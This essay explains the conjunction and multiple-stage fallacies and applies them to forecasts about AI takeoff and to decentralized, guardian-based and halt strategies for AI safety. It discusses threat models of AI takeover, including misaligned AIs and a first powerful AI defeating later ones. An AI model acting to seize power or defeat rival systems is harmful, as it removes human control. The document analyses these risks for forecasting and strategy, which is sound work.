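People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but in another version of the test, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

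Professional forecasters did no better with world events. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group, asked for the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension, gave 0.47%. That is more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

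The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Readers can make the same mistake with a story about decentralized AI. If AI improves gradually, open models can keep up, which will give defenders good tools to protect themselves. A reader may find the last step convincing and forget to multiply by the chance of the earlier ones. In the shared-cause example, defense has an 88% chance given the earlier steps, but the whole story has a 33% chance.

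They also warn that judging a plan by imagining scenarios biases people toward expecting success. Success follows one sequence of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. Twenty independent ways to fail, each with a 3% chance, give a 46% chance of at least one failure. Buterin's city of 2042, which beats a virus with air testers and locally made vaccines, is easier to picture than the many ways it could fail, because no single failure stands out.

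Detailed stories of doom deserve the same suspicion. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction. "AI 2027" has many details, so its exact sequence of events is very unlikely, even if some kind of AI takeover isn't.

### Why a long list looks too unlikely

The opposite mistake is to break an outcome into stages, give each a middling probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall.

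By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's method put his chance of passing the other two at 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. He objects that Silver apparently didn't imagine how different the world would have to be for Trump to get that far. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, so the last two should look easier.

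A list can also include stages that turn out to be unnecessary. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never happened. And people are reluctant to assign high probabilities. Someone who never gives any stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage plan more than 11%, however good the plan is. A skeptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

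Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages going well. He also wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy, which is fair because one famous failure doesn't show how often the method fails.

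But conditioning properly is hard even for someone who tries. A commenter pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most later stages more likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages seems too strong. The chain rule is correct, and people who give it up have to rely on the kind of intuition that failed in the Linda experiment.

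His warning still applies to the four conditions. If someone split defense into protection from hackers, diseases, drones and propaganda, with a 70% chance for each, multiplying would give a 24% chance of all four. But a society organized enough to stop one of these threats would probably do better against the others. Trump's stages also had a shared cause, his popularity, so each success was a reason to raise the estimate for the next stage. Some of the four conditions also conflict, so success in diffusion is a reason to lower the estimate for defense.

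### What forecasters have published

No one seems to have published a forecast of all four conditions together. Forecasts of single conditions are also scarce, and most address something slightly different from the condition itself.

The closest estimates concern takeoff. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting general events. They estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

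When the participants then supposed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the consequences of such an ability than their first answers suggested.

A threefold acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to just over two months, which isn't the same as a sudden jump. A leader four months ahead would then be 3.3 times as capable as its follower, up from 1.5 times. Whether that still counts as a slow takeoff depends on how quickly followers and defenders could respond.

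*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, makes both extremes of takeoff speed look less likely. The project's revised model includes the time needed to train a new AI after each software improvement, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. One author also thinks takeoffs of five years or more are quite unlikely once the model accounts for AI speeding up work on hardware. The project measures takeoff from AI that can replace a leading company's programmers to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. After that, AI could go far beyond human level quickly or take years to do so. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

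There is better evidence about how one forecast depends on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what experts expected in May and June 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. These are the medians:

| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
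| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, which supports the link between slow takeoff and defense. But the two scenarios describe how capable AI will be by 2030, so they don't separate when AI reaches human level from how fast it improves afterward.

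The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could slow diffusion but might not stop developers elsewhere.

An earlier survey of the panel shows that such numbers are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* gave a 28% chance of slow AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the figure should have been described as the chance that, of three scenarios, the slow one would match reality best. A scenario can be the best match without describing events accurately.

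Experts have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

In spring 2026, the panels forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panels' estimates probably lean toward slow progress.

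Kilian and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to treat such questions together, using a method described by Convergence Analysis. They listed 14 features of the future, including how widely AI spreads, how fast it changes and how well safety methods work. The possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios. They surveyed experts on each feature, then used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of answers. This method accounts for links between features, but the result is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

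### Why success could be more likely than all four

A decentralized strategy could succeed without meeting all four conditions. If the conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being met, the strategy would have a 13% chance of success if all four were necessary and a 48% chance if any three were enough. At 80% each, those chances would be 41% and 82%.

The conditions come in degrees, and a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another. If defenders can cope with a leader up to twice as capable as they are, they can tolerate a six-month lag when capability doubles every 12 months but not when it doubles every 3. A forecaster who gives each condition a single yes-or-no probability misses these tradeoffs.

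Substitutes could also raise the joint probability. A pause could make up for a fast takeoff, and a few trustworthy systems near the frontier might be enough even if most developers failed at alignment. If each substitute worked half the time when needed, the effective chance of each of those two conditions would rise from 60% to 80%, and the joint probability from 13% to 23%. Defense is much harder to replace without giving up decentralization, because the alternative is to limit who can have dangerous AI.

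The overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on what happens when some condition fails. Take the middle estimate of 7% for all four, and suppose the strategy succeeds 90% of the time when they hold. It can still fail then because the conditions also have to last. If the strategy succeeds 40% of the time when they don't all hold, its overall chance is 44%. If it succeeds only 10% of the time without all four, its overall chance falls to 16%.

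The experts' forecasts suggest that many of them expect the world to survive without all four conditions. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave a 95% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe up to 2050. Someone who thought survival required all four conditions could hardly give that forecast unless they also thought all four were very likely. But the forecast leaves out takeovers that kill too few people to count as a catastrophe, and a decentralized strategy could fail without causing mass death.

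### Centralized strategies are conjunctions too

Relying on a single guardian requires a lead secure enough that nobody can overtake or steal it, an aligned AI system, and a trustworthy person or institution in charge of that system. If these conditions are independent and each has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 22%. At 80% each, it is 51%. Both figures are higher than for four conditions at the same odds because there is one fewer probability to multiply.

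That advantage could disappear with a slightly different list. The guardian's successors also have to be trustworthy, and counting that as a fourth requirement at 60% lowers the combined probability to the same 13%. The difficulty of each requirement matters more than the number of requirements. The guardian's alignment has to succeed only once, so a 60% chance for the guardian may correspond to a much lower chance for a decentralized strategy, although a single failure is also enough to ruin the guardian's plan.

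The guardian's requirements also affect one another. A secure lead leaves time for alignment, but rushing to gain that lead uses up the time. The people most eager to control such a system may be the least suitable, and a perfectly obedient AI makes an untrustworthy person in control of it more dangerous.

If a secure lead has a 50% chance, alignment has a 60% chance given the lead, and a trustworthy holder has a 30% chance given both, then the chance of all three together is 9%. If the chance of a trustworthy holder is 60% instead, the total is 18%. Much of the disagreement about centralized plans is about how likely a trustworthy holder is, which is a judgment about governments and companies more than about technology.

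The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a world with many superintelligent AIs would probably be safer than a world with one. They imagine that each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats the rest, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, which might be enough to protect people.

If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance of having enough aligned AIs depends on how many allies people need. There is a 32% chance that at least three are aligned, but only a 4% chance that at least five are. If the 20 are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is 10% however many are needed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die in long wars between AIs, but still tentatively prefer having many AIs.

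People may not get to choose between the two worlds. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first powerful AI defeats the second if it can prepare an attack before the second has arrived and prepared a defense. If the second AI arrives four months later and needs two months to prepare a defense, it survives only if an attack takes more than six months to prepare. If attacks take days to prepare, a lag of months nearly guarantees a single winner, whatever strategy people intended.

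An international halt also requires several conditions to hold together, since countries have to agree to it, catch cheaters, and keep it going until somebody has made AI safe. If the decentralized, centralized and halt strategies each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27%. But the strategies can interfere with one another, so their chances may not be independent. A government racing for a secure lead gives its rivals a reason to reject a halt, and a halt that banned open-weight models would take away tools that a decentralized strategy depends on.
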